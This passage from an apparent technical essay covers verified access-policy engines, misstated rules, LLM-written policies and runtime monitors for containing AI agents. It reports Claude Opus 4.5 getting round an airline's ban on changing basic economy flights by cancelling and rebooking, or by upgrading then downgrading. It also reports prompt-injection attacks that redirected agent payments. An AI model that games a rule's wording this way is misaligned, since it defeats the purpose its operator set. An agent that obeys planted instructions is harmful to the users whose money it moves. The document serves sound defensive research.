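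Cedar, the language of AWS's tool gateway, reduces the problem by limiting what people can write. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, proved on paper that their translation of policies into formulas is sound and complete. The translation is also decidable, meaning that some method always reaches an answer, although a solver with a time limit may stop before it does. On their example applications, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

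An example from Cutler and colleagues shows how a false alarm arises. A rule applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar does not allow circular membership, so the rule can never apply. But if the formula leaves out that fact, the solver can return two teams that contain each other as a counterexample. Stating the ban for all teams would remove the false alarm, but general statements of that form can make solvers time out or return "unknown". Cedar's translation therefore states the ban only for the users, teams and other items that the policy's expressions refer to. Cutler and colleagues proved that this is enough, because a policy cannot depend on anything else.

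### Whether the engine agrees with the model

The proofs discussed so far are about a model. The engine that decides on real requests is an ordinary program, and a bug in it could allow a request that would be denied under the model. With a tool gateway, the engine is the check itself, so its correctness falls under premise 3 of the containment argument. With a storage bucket, the engine is part of the system that the check's assumptions describe, so its correctness falls under premise 5.

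Cedar's developers modeled the engine in Lean and proved several properties of the model. A request that matches a forbid is always denied, and so is one that matches no permit. To save time, the engine evaluates only the policies that could apply to the caller and resource at hand, and a proof shows that this shortcut never grants a request that should be denied by skipping a forbid. Another proof shows that policies that pass Cedar's validator do not fail with certain errors when they run. This matters for security because the engine counts only policies that evaluate to true, so a forbid that ended in an error would have no effect.

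The engine that customers run is a separate program, written by hand in Rust for speed, and the Lean proofs do not cover it directly. The developers check it with differential testing. They generate random policies, data and requests, give the same input to the Lean model and the Rust program, and investigate whenever the answers differ. Cutler and colleagues report that this and related random tests had found nearly two dozen bugs, and that work on the proofs had revealed several more. HCSS's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023), the summary of a conference talk by one of the developers, reports that some of the bugs were in the model.

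More than 200 AWS services use the same engine to decide whether to allow a request, and it makes over a billion decisions a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how AWS spent four years replacing this engine with a verified version, which went into service in early 2024. The team wrote a specification and an efficient implementation in Dafny and proved that the two always give the same answer. A purpose-built compiler then translated the implementation into Java.

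Wildcard matching illustrates what such a proof does. The specification takes about ten lines to define when a text matches a pattern. A person can read it and agree that it is right, but running it could take exponentially long. The implementation is much faster but much harder to follow, with 220 lines, half of which are there only to help the proof. Dafny has verified that the two give the same result for every pattern and text, so a reviewer can read the specification to learn what the engine does.

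Writing the right specification was harder, because none existed. The old engine had been in use for about a decade and customers depended on how it behaved, so the new one had to behave identically. The team worked out the specification from the old code and its documentation. Random tests of an early version against the old engine exposed 13 differences, which the team corrected. The team later proved 52 statements it expected to be true of the specification. Throughout 2023, it ran successive versions of the new engine alongside the old one on live requests and compared the answers, which revealed seven more differences. One arose because the team had ignored milliseconds in dates to keep the proofs simple, while the old engine took them into account. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second.

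All seven late mismatches were errors in the specification, not in the proofs or tools. Dafny had correctly proved that the code matched a slightly wrong description. Only comparison with the running system could reveal the errors.

The result still depends on the proof tools, the new compiler and about 1,500 lines that describe how Java's standard library behaves. The team found and fixed several bugs in the compiler by testing it on random programs. Most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days until the team made the proofs more robust.

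Chakarov and colleagues argue that their engine offers more assurance than Cedar's because the code that runs is derived from verified code rather than written separately by hand. That seems right, although outsiders can examine Cedar's public model and code but not AWS's closed engine. The agreement on 10¹⁵ requests is excellent evidence about ordinary traffic but weaker evidence about an agent that tries odd policies, because the last mismatches were in unusual cases, such as rare combinations of wildcards.

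### Several policies at once

A proof about the bucket's policy does not establish who can read the reports, because AWS usually consults more than one policy. The bucket and the caller may each have a policy, and the organisation may impose limits on both. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show that analysing each policy separately and combining the results gives wrong answers.

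In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read from a bucket in account 222. (A role is an identity that people or programs can take on.)

- The bucket's policy grants access to account 111, but Ace has no policy of its own. AWS denies the request.
- Ace's own policy grants access, but the bucket has no policy. AWS denies the request.
- The bucket's policy grants access to account 111, and Ace's own policy grants access too. AWS allows the request.

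When Zelkova analyses the bucket's policy alone, it finds that the policy does not grant access to Ace, because the policy names only the account. That verdict is the same in the first and third cases, although AWS allows the request in the third. By naming the account, the bucket's owner lets the account's administrator pass the permission on, and no analysis of a single policy can represent this. If nothing denies the request, the rule for two accounts is

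allowed = I ∧ (B_role ∨ B_account)

where I means that the role's own policy grants access, and B_role and B_account mean that the bucket's policy grants it to the role or to its account.

Barnett and colleagues built a tool that follows such chains of permission and still uses Zelkova for each individual policy. To test it, they generated about 1,500 cases covering the possible combinations of policy types and verdicts, and the tool agreed with the real engine on all of them. A second program, which they wrote to follow AWS's public documentation, missed two edge cases, and AWS has since corrected the documentation.

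The tests did not vary how each policy was written. To cover such variation, Barnett and colleagues rely on Zelkova's heavy testing and more than seven years in production. AWS has proved that its engine matches a specification, but only tests and experience support the link between the engine and Zelkova's formulas.

The new tool handles about two million requests a week inside AWS and answers 99% of them within 349 milliseconds. One internal security team uses it to list everyone who could reach especially sensitive customer data.

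Even a correct analysis of all the permissions may not establish the property that matters. Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026), in *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies*, study buildings where locks, lamps and smoke detectors exchange messages through AWS. When each device has only the permissions it needs, a message from an untrusted device can still influence a critical one through others in between. Their tool uses a solver to work out which devices can send messages to which, then searches the resulting network for unwanted paths. They prove a property of the whole network, which no check of a single device's permissions could establish.

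### Proofs that an AI writes

Most companies can't commit a large team to a policy engine for four years, but verification may be starting to take less work. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*).

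The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Claude turned tests of this kind into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, they establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

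A program checks every step of those 180 million lines, so people need to read only the statements that the proofs establish. A proof that a policy engine never crashes is far weaker than a proof that it grants exactly the requests it should, because an engine that never crashes could still let a stranger read the reports. To prove the stronger statement, somebody first has to specify what the engine should do. In AWS's project, the specification, proofs and implementation together took about a third of the effort, and the compiler and testing took the rest, so easier proofs would have shortened only part of the work.

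## Rules that omit or misstate what was meant

Even a fully verified policy engine applies only the rules someone wrote. Premise 4 of the containment argument requires those rules to forbid everything that matters, but written rules often differ from what their owner meant.

Let *F* be the set of actions that the owner meant to forbid, and *D* the set of actions that the written rules deny. Actions in *F* but not in *D*, written *F* \ *D*, are loopholes. Actions in *D* but not in *F*, written *D* \ *F*, are useful work that the check refuses. A policy is incomplete if *F* \ *D* contains anything at all. Premise 4 requires *F* \ *D* to be empty but puts no limit on *D* \ *F*, which is why the rulebook "deny everything" satisfies it. (Harm can also come from a combination of actions that are each acceptable, and these sets of single actions leave that out.)

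For the company with the quarterly reports, *F* contains every change that would let a stranger read a report. The Rego rule denies only changes that set `acl` to `public-read`. But the bucket can also have an access policy, like the one someone edited for the lobby screen, which the rule does not check. A change that used an access policy to open the reports to everyone would therefore be in *F* \ *D*.

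The rule also blocks harmless access. If another team keeps the images for the company's public website in a bucket, the check blocks public access to them, even though it would harm nobody. The English sentence "no storage bucket may be readable by the public" also rules this out, so the company's wording was already broader than its purpose. The owner may not have thought about website images until someone complained, and must then decide whether they belong in *F*.

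The missing check on access policies is an omission, because no rule covers the case. In a misstatement, a rule covers the case, but its text means something other than its author intended. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) give an example in *RAISE*. A company wants its finance managers to make payments only during business hours and only on approved invoices, except that requests from the corporate network do not need an approved invoice. An author might naturally write this exception as a separate permit. In Cedar one matching permit is enough, so the exception would also waive the business-hours limit, and a manager on the corporate network could make payments at night.

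Someone who knows the policy language well can find a misstatement by studying the rule, but can find an omission by studying the rules only if they already have the missing case in mind.

### Two misstatements in real systems

AWS uses its CodeBuild service to automatically build and test some of its own open-source projects on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change to these projects, and building a proposed change means running a stranger's code, possibly on a machine that holds credentials. The projects therefore had a filter that was supposed to start a build only for people whose GitHub account numbers were on a trusted list.

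The filter was a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. It can match anywhere unless the markers `^` and `$` tie it to the beginning and end of the text. Four projects had left the markers out. InfoQ's *Two Missing Characters* explains that their filters therefore accepted any account number that contained a trusted number. According to AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), an outsider could predictably acquire such a number and use it to gain administrative permissions over the project.

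The security company Wiz reported the problem on 25 August 2025, after demonstrating on one project that it could have committed its own code. One of the four projects, AWS's software kit for JavaScript, is part of the web console customers use to manage their accounts, so the damage could have spread widely. AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours. It also replaced credentials and added protection to builds that hold them, then audited its other open-source projects for the same mistake. AWS found from its logs that nobody else had used the gap. It published the case on 15 January 2026 and stressed that the fault was in the projects' settings, not in CodeBuild. Premise 3 of the containment argument held, since the service applied the filters exactly as written, but premise 4 failed.

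The second case concerns Gatekeeper, the add-on that checks requests to a Kubernetes cluster. Its public library includes a rule that admits container images only from approved sources. Huawei Cloud's *k8sallowedrepos* describes the first version of the rule, which requires an image's name to start with one of the strings on a list that the administrator supplies.

Aqua Security's *OPA Gatekeeper Bypass Reveals Risks in Kubernetes Policy Engines* describes this gap in a rule meant to accept images only from sources that an administrator lists. The rule checks only whether an image's full name begins with a listed entry. A slash separates the source from the rest of the name, so an entry without the final slash also matches longer source names, which may belong to someone else. The rule works if every entry ends in a slash, but an administrator who assumes that it compares whole names would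 see nothing wrong with leaving the slash out. Aqua Security found many lists with this flaw in use, and a similar weakness in a policy for Kyverno, another policy engine.

Aqua Security and Gatekeeper's security team then developed a second version of the rule that accepts only exact names, unless the administrator uses an asterisk to mark where other text may follow. Chainguard's registry rule uses this version, with the pattern `cgr.dev/*`. The second version is an alternative to the first and did not replace it in clusters already using it. Aqua Security therefore also updated its scanner, Trivy, to detect open-ended entries, and its *Gatekeeper repo reference is ambiguously open-ended* rates them as a high-severity problem.

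Neither mistake showed up in ordinary use. Trusted contributors could start builds and a typical stranger could not. Approved images ran, and an image from a well-known outside registry failed. An engineer who tried a few obvious cases would have concluded that the rules worked.

### What analysis can find

Some rules are almost certainly mistakes, whatever their owner wanted. These include a policy that no request can satisfy, a permit that a forbid always overrides, and a permit that applies to every request, such as the discount rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. A solver can find all of these from the policy alone.

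The build filter admitted some account numbers and rejected most, so it was not a mistake of this type. To find its error, an analyst needs a second statement of what the owner wanted. If the owner lists the trusted numbers separately, a solver can easily find a number that the filter accepts but the list does not contain. Without that list, a scanner can still flag the missing markers, but only after somebody has recognised the omission as a common mistake and written a check for it.

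Analyzing a policy alone cannot reveal that it omits something its writers intended. Suppose two companies have the same Rego rule about `public-read`. One publishes its reports on purpose, through an access policy, and wants to block only the older `acl` setting. The other does not want strangers to read its reports at all. The rule is complete for the first company and incomplete for the second. A program that examines only the rule receives the same input from both, so however good its solver is, it must give both the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

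The second company can solve its problem by writing down its requirement and having a solver compare the policy with it. People can leave things out of requirements too, but an error now gets through only if the policy and the requirement share it, which is less likely if different people wrote them.

### Policies that models translate

Most organisations keep their policies in ordinary prose. Engineers used to have to translate these policies into formal rules, but language models can now do it in minutes.

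Zhou and colleagues measured how often frontier models correctly translate an English requirement into a Cedar policy. They used a solver to run a set of checks on each policy. Some checks set an upper or lower bound on access, like those for the reports bucket. Others test whether a given kind of work is possible at all.

On 375 test scenarios, 98% of GPT-6 Astra's policies were valid Cedar, but only 34% passed every check. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 31%. Both models passed roughly 70% of the individual checks, so a typical policy was mostly right but had at least one error. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and newer models may do better.

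Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of correct policies, and it passed every check in 43% of scenarios. This rose to 64% when they showed it the checks it had failed, with sample requests that exposed the errors, and let it try again. Specialising helps even more than this feedback. A small model solved 243 of 256 new cases after further training on 1,024 cases from one invented organisation with a fixed set of roles and actions.

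All these results depend on the checks, which an automated pipeline generated from the same requirements. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a solver cannot establish whether the checks match what the English means. Some of the frontier models' errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. A policy can also pass every check and still be wrong if the checks omit something the owner cared about.

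In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used one model to write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a written policy. A program then looks for syntax errors, rules that do not fit the tools, rules that can never have an effect and conflicting rules, and returns what it finds to the model. A second model judges whether the rules mean the same as the original text.

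Mondl and colleagues tested this on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with electronic medical records. Other researchers had written the policy and hand-coded 23 of its rules. Mondl's team ran recordings of earlier agents through their own Cedar rules, plus some technical constraints from the hand-coded version. Among the recordings in which an agent tried to change a medical record, the rules blocked all 99 with adversarial instructions and 253 of the 259 with ordinary tasks.

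Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rate as broad coverage of the policy. They may be right, but the rules treated ordinary and adversarial work almost identically, and the study did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under them. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before each change, so an agent can break both while entering a correct order for the right patient. The experiment is good evidence that models can turn a long policy into many working rules, but it provides little evidence about how much of the refused work was harmful.

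### What goes wrong in translation

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) looked more closely at the errors. In its system, a model proposes rules for an agent's tool calls, and ordinary programs do everything else. The model must choose from a fixed list of conditions that engineers prepared for each domain, such as "the user has not confirmed". It goes through the policy five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts. Programs then check whether each rule could ever work with the available tools.

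A mid-sized open model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used, and 29 of them (37%) had a structural defect. For a similar set of retail tasks, 7 of 53 candidates (13%) had one. Many candidates were duplicates, and the system ended up with 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Yu and colleagues then repeated the process on a fresh set of candidates with the checks switched off, which produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Of these, 8 airline rules and 3 retail rules could not function.

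A larger model did not remove the problem. Six of the 91 candidate rules from a frontier model depended on information missing from the tool call. Another of its rules would have blocked every call because it required users to log in and the airline system had no login tool.

These defects are relatively easy to catch because the rule cannot work. Rules that worked but did the wrong thing were more troublesome.

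| The written policy | What the model produced | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the user before doing anything else | A rule that blocked every tool until then, including the two that authenticate users | A structural check |
| Make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment | A ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue | Replaying old conversations |
| Basic economy flights cannot be modified | A rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows | A second model's review of the refusals |
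| Create a calendar event only if the user asked for its title and participants | A check that the user had asked for some change | An attack that succeeded |
| Send refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card | No rule | An audit of the program that measured violations |

The ban on payment requests passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues discovered the problem by replaying conversations in which an agent had completed its task without any rules. The ban would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. Replaying is good at finding rules that refuse too much, because the conversations are full of legitimate work, but it is much less useful for finding loopholes, which may involve calls that none of the recorded agents made.

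An independent set of rules can contain the same error it is meant to find. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate, handwritten set. Its rule for cabin upgrades contained the same mistake as the model's, so comparing the two did not reveal it. The handwritten set also failed to properly enforce the refund restriction and a ban on exchanging an item for itself. Under the model's rules, 3.3% of the retail agent's changes appeared to break the policy. After Yu and colleagues added the two missing rules to their measuring program, the figure was 6.9%.

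The audit that exposed these gaps used a model from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a second judge. It disagreed with the handwritten rules on 77 of 159 calls. In 30 of those cases the judge was factually wrong according to the records, for example because it treated future flights as already flown. Such errors are a reason for caution about systems that leave the final judgement of meaning to a model, although newer models may make fewer of them. Another 43 disagreements were about how to read the policy. It requires the user's confirmation before "any action" that changes the database, and the judge and the handwritten rules differed on whether one "yes" could cover several announced changes. Someone with authority over the policy has to settle such a question, because translating the policy into rules cannot.

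Compared with having no rules, the translated rules still reduced the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the retail agent's from 30.8% to 6.9%. That is a good result for an owner who wants fewer mistakes, but for containment the remaining violations matter more. Most of the retail ones came from clauses that the model had never turned into rules, so an agent can break those clauses every time.

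### Determinism and correctness

A deterministic engine always gives the same answer to the same request. This is useful for audits, but as Ravindran and Deochake (2026) warn in *ToolGuardian*, "determinism is not the same as correctness". ToolGuardian uses logical rules about what each third-party tool can do to decide whether an agent may install and use it. Ravindran and Deochake describe these rules as a specification that a computer can execute, which does not prove that the policy is complete. A wrong rule, a missing exception or a missing fact about a tool can each produce a wrong decision, which the engine will repeat whenever it gets the same request.

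In their own tests, they gave the rules increasingly detailed evidence about eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. With evidence from watching the tools run, the rules made the right decision for 88% of them. Adding an analysis of the tools' source code reduced this to 81%. The rules then rejected seven malicious tools instead of six, but also rejected two harmless ones that had powerful features for legitimate reasons. They admitted the other six harmless tools only with restrictions.

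In a second test, the rules gave the correct result for all 20 tool uses, each evaluated in the context of a task. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules. The perfect score therefore shows that the program does what its designers intended, but it cannot reveal cases they overlooked.

### Does default deny solve the problem?

Omissions are arguably dangerous only if the check permits actions that no rule mentions. A default-deny check refuses those actions.

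*KubeFence* (Cesarano and Natella, 2025) is a strict version of this for Kubernetes. Many applications come with a Helm chart, a set of templates from which administrators generate the configuration for their own cluster. KubeFence fills in the templates in different ways and combines the resulting configurations into a list of the settings and values the application could need. A program in front of the cluster refuses any request that contains anything not on the list.

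Cesarano and Natella tested KubeFence on five applications. The resource types in the study have 4,882 configurable fields, and KubeFence left between 56 and 174 of them open, depending on the application. The researchers then inserted 15 known dangerous settings into each application's configuration, and KubeFence blocked every one. Kubernetes' standard permission system blocked none, because it controls access to whole types of resource, not individual settings.

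KubeFence blocks thousands of unused fields, so nobody has to foresee how each one might cause harm. At most 174 fields remain open, few enough for an owner to go through them all and see what is still possible.

But each open field may still permit too much. In one of Cesarano and Natella's examples, the generated policy accepts any text as the name of a container image, so it does not restrict where the image comes from. KubeFence can limit such a field to trusted values, but only if someone chooses to restrict it and knows which values to trust. It also leaves a risky field open when the application uses it, and it does not check whether a chart includes more than the application needs. The 15 dangerous settings in the test were all known in advance, so the test shows that KubeFence blocks known problems. The test did not include an agent searching for harmful uses of the fields left open.

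The build filter and the Gatekeeper rule were also allowlists. Default deny gave no protection in either case because the permission as written covered more than its author thought.

A permission can be too broad even when its text is exactly what the owner intended. Yu and colleagues tested a banking agent whose policy allowed payments to anyone the user had named or had dealt with before. They placed instructions in documents the agent would read, telling it to send money to an attacker. The rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent responded to such an instruction by paying someone the user had dealt with before but had not asked it to pay, which the policy permitted. To prevent this, the rule would have to tie each payment to a request for that payment, which Yu and colleagues did not try.

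### The cost in refused work

Default deny moves errors from *F* \ *D* to *D* \ *F*, and how much is lost depends heavily on the kind of work. Yu and colleagues measured the loss in four settings where the agent could act mainly on people, places and files the user had named. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes ordinary tasks and how often planted instructions redirect it.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed, without rules | With rules | Attacks that succeeded, without rules | With rules |
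|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Team messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5% | 0.0% |

The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance, but in team messaging the rules made the agent almost useless. A user might ask it to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team, without giving the article's address. The agent then has to get the address from Bob's message, but an attacker's planted link also arrives in a message. The rule checks only whether the user named the target, so it can't distinguish the two links and must block both or allow both unless it gets more information.

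An earlier set of messaging rules had seemed to block less useful work. Under it, the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks, but 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. One rule checked a field called `recipient` in calls that had no such field, so it never refused anything. Correcting the rule stopped the attacks, but it also stopped most of the useful work that had been getting through.

Most companies would relax the rules rather than accept an agent that fails six tasks out of seven, and each new permission could be broader than they realise. Mondl and colleagues warn that if policies are too restrictive, developers may disable the protection altogether. Chainguard advises administrators to introduce a new rule in warning mode, so that it does not interrupt existing work, and to enforce it once they have dealt with the warnings. This is sensible for human colleagues, but a rule in warning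 mode denies nothing, so it cannot contain an agent until the administrator starts enforcing it.

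## Forbidden outcomes reached by permitted steps

A policy can have the right rule for every action and still fail, because some outcomes take more than one action. Suppose staff at the company with the quarterly reports prepare its web pages in a shared drafts bucket. The agent may copy a report into the drafts bucket, because colleagues edit reports there. It may also publish files from the drafts bucket on the website, because that is how pictures get online. If it copies a report and then publishes the copy, strangers can read the report, even though the owner had a good reason to permit each step.

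A check without memory can prevent a forbidden outcome reached by permitted steps only by forbidding one of those steps. If it permits a set of actions, it also permits them in any order and any number of times. To block "copy, then publish", for example, the owner has to forbid copying or publishing entirely. Cedar's rules have no memory, so they have this limitation.

To keep both steps, the owner needs a rule about the history of actions or about the state they produce.

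| What the rule is about | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | Nobody may publish directly from the reports bucket | A report that passed through the drafts bucket first |
| The history | Nobody may publish a file that came from the reports bucket | A report that reached the drafts bucket by an unrecorded route |
| The resulting state | The website may not hold a file with the same contents as a report | A report that was online for an hour between two checks |

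A state rule applies whatever steps the agent took, including ones nobody anticipated, but it cannot detect a violation that lies only in their order. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* gives an example from a benchmark that simulates a shop and grades agents mainly on the final contents of a database. The shop's policy forbids changing an order's address after changing its items. In three of 1,368 runs, an agent changed the address after the items, in a later turn of the conversation. All three runs got full marks because the database ended up correct.

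### Changing a ticket that could not be changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 describes an agent that found permitted routes to a forbidden outcome without being told to look for them. The agent was working on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. The benchmark's airline tasks resemble those on which Reddy and colleagues tested their gates. The written policy prohibited changes to flights on basic economy tickets. Some customers asked for such changes, and the test counted refusal as the correct response.

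Opus 4.5 found two ways to help customers who wanted to change basic economy flights. In the first, it cancelled the reservation and booked a new one on the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification" under the policy. The second used a rule that let passengers change cabin class even if they held a basic economy ticket. The model upgraded the ticket, with the customer paying the difference, and then changed the flights, as the policy allowed for every other class. It could then downgrade the ticket again.

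In its written reasoning about a customer who had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking", and Anthropic concluded that the behaviour appeared to come from empathy. After working out the upgrade route, the model also compared its plan with the text of the policy and noted, "This would be within policy!"

The test scored these runs as failures. The behaviour persisted in several versions of the model that Anthropic tested. Anthropic then stated in the policy that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one, and the model stopped using the loopholes. The system card gives no rates from before or after the change, so the finding shows that this model responded to a stated purpose, but not how reliably it would do so elsewhere.

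Anthropic also corrected some of the airline tasks and their grading. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original version and 87.8% on the corrected one. The corrections also addressed other errors, so the difference does not measure how often the model used a loophole. Sierra's later *𝜏³-Bench* includes fixes from outside contributors, several of them from Anthropic.

The model read the airline's policy as prose and no engine enforced it, so the case is not a failure of policy-as-code. However, an engine that checked each call separately against the same wording would have the same gap. It would deny a flight change on a basic economy ticket but allow an upgrade and then a flight change on the upgraded ticket. It would also allow a new booking after any cancellation the policy permits.

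FORGE, the monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translates part of the airline policy into a rule that denies a flight change if the reservation's current cabin is basic economy. Taken by itself, the rule no longer applies once the agent has upgraded the ticket. *Soteria* (2026), which describes another monitor for AI agents, translates the policy into 24 formulas about the agent's whole series of actions, including "Basic economy cannot be modified". To block the upgrade route, such a formula has to refer to the cabin the customer originally bought.

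Anthropic's repair is harder to carry over to a policy engine. A model that understands English can apply "prevent any path to a modification" to routes that nobody listed, if it complies, but a policy engine needs a definition based on data it can observe. For the upgrade route, the original cabin is enough. For the other route, the airline has to decide which new bookings count as replacements for a cancelled one, and its definition will also affect customers who cancel one trip and genuinely decide to take another.

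### Whether the model did anything wrong

Some observers thought the test was at fault and the model was right. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi called the behaviour aligned as long as nobody had told the model to follow the spirit of the rules. Thezvi added that human representatives had done the same for them, and that an airline that dislikes it can "Fix the rule". Anthropic, in the launch announcement thezvi quotes, described the behaviour as the kind of creative problem solving customers had praised, but conceded that in other contexts it could count as reward hacking, or gaming a rule in an unintended way.

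The test's answers are also an imperfect guide to what an airline would want. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the original version's 50 airline tasks, excluding the others for problems such as ambiguous descriptions and answer keys that contradict the policy. One simulated customer in that version asks the agent to cancel and rebook if a change is impossible, so the test's designers were familiar with the idea.

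But the agent was working for the airline, and the system card calls the result an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent". The original version of the policy, reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), also tells the agent to deny requests that are against the policy and not to offer "procedures not provided by the user or available tools". Suggesting an upgrade as a way round the ban arguably breaks that last instruction.

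The upgrade is fairly easy to defend if the customer keeps the better ticket, since the airline has sold a more flexible product at its normal price. It is much harder to defend if the agent downgrades the ticket afterwards, because the customer then has a basic economy ticket for different flights and the upgrade served only to get round the ban. Whether the agent behaved well matters little, though, to an owner who needs containment. If the airline did mean to prevent every change, its written rules permitted a series of actions that led to one, so premise 4 of the containment argument was false.

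### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that remembers earlier steps can prevent many of these outcomes. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can base its decisions on the steps so far and the next step, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

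Three conditions follow. It must be possible to judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. And every violation must occur after some finite number of steps. A policy that meets these conditions is called a safety property, and it amounts to a requirement that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, let σ be a run and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. A policy is a safety property if

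σ violates the policy ⇒ for some *i*, every continuation of σ[..*i*] violates it.

"No stranger ever reads a report" is a safety property: it is violated the moment a stranger first reads one, and no later step can undo that. A monitor can therefore stop the leak through the drafts bucket, but only if it still has a record of the first step when it checks the second. That record can be very small. Schneider's example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it permits sending only in the first.

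"Every customer who pays eventually receives a ticket" is not a safety property, because at any moment the ticket might still arrive. A monitor can stop the airline from doing anything else after it takes a payment, but it cannot make the airline issue the ticket.

The monitor also cannot exactly enforce policies about what information an output reveals. Suppose the company wants to publish a summary that reveals nothing about its unpublished figures. Whether a summary reveals anything depends on what it would have contained if the figures had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter policy, such as "publish nothing after reading the figures", but this also blocks harmless summaries.

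A monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. A rule that nobody may wait longer than ten seconds is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by preventing time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gives exact conditions for enforcement when a system has both. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes earlier work on monitors that can also suppress actions or insert new ones, which lets them enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Such a monitor might issue the missing ticket itself.

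### Whether permitted changes can ever leak a right

Schneider's monitor blocks a bad step when the program attempts it. An owner might prefer to know in advance whether any series of permitted steps could lead to a bad one. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no method can answer this for every system.

They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table if certain rights are present. One command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it, and others might create or delete users and files. A right leaks if a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. The problem is to decide, given the commands and a starting table, whether any series of commands can leak a particular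 right.

The proof makes the table simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols on a tape. Each user stands for one square of the tape, so creating a user lengthens it. Rights record which symbol is on each square and which square comes next, and the commands carry out the machine's instructions. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine stops. A method that could always decide whether this right leaks could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

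The theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any system expressible in the model is safe. A given system may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove it. Designers can get a general method by restricting the model. If no command can create users or objects, only a finite number of tables are possible, so a program can in principle search them all, although this may take impractically long. A general method also exists if each command makes only one change to the table, but then no command can both create a file and make its creator the owner, as ordinary systems do.

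The theorem does not apply to Cedar's analysis because a request to a Cedar engine does not change the policy. The solver therefore has to consider every request under one fixed policy, but not every later version of it. The same is true of Zelkova. As a result, neither analysis covers what a series of policy changes could allow. Even if today's policy is proven to keep strangers out, someone with permission to edit it may be able to let them in tomorrow.

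The owner can make up for this by repeating the proof before each change and refusing any change for which the proof fails. This prevents the leak despite the theorem, because a right can leak only through a particular change, and the owner can refuse that change without having predicted it.

### Rules over an agent's history

FORGE applies the idea of a monitor with memory to AI agents. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Owners write their rules in Datalog, a database query language that can follow a chain of influence of any length. Before the agent acts, the engine works out everything the rules imply about the action and its recorded history, and FORGE blocks the action if that includes a denial. Datalog always reaches an answer when the set of facts is finite, so the engine never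 has to return "unknown".

The published example concerns a coding agent that can push code, meaning that it sends its changes to a shared repository. The rule requires a security scan of every edit before a push. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
covered(Edit) :- passed_scan(Scan), depends_on(Scan, Edit).
deny(Action)  :- is_push(Action), edit(Edit), not covered(Edit).
```

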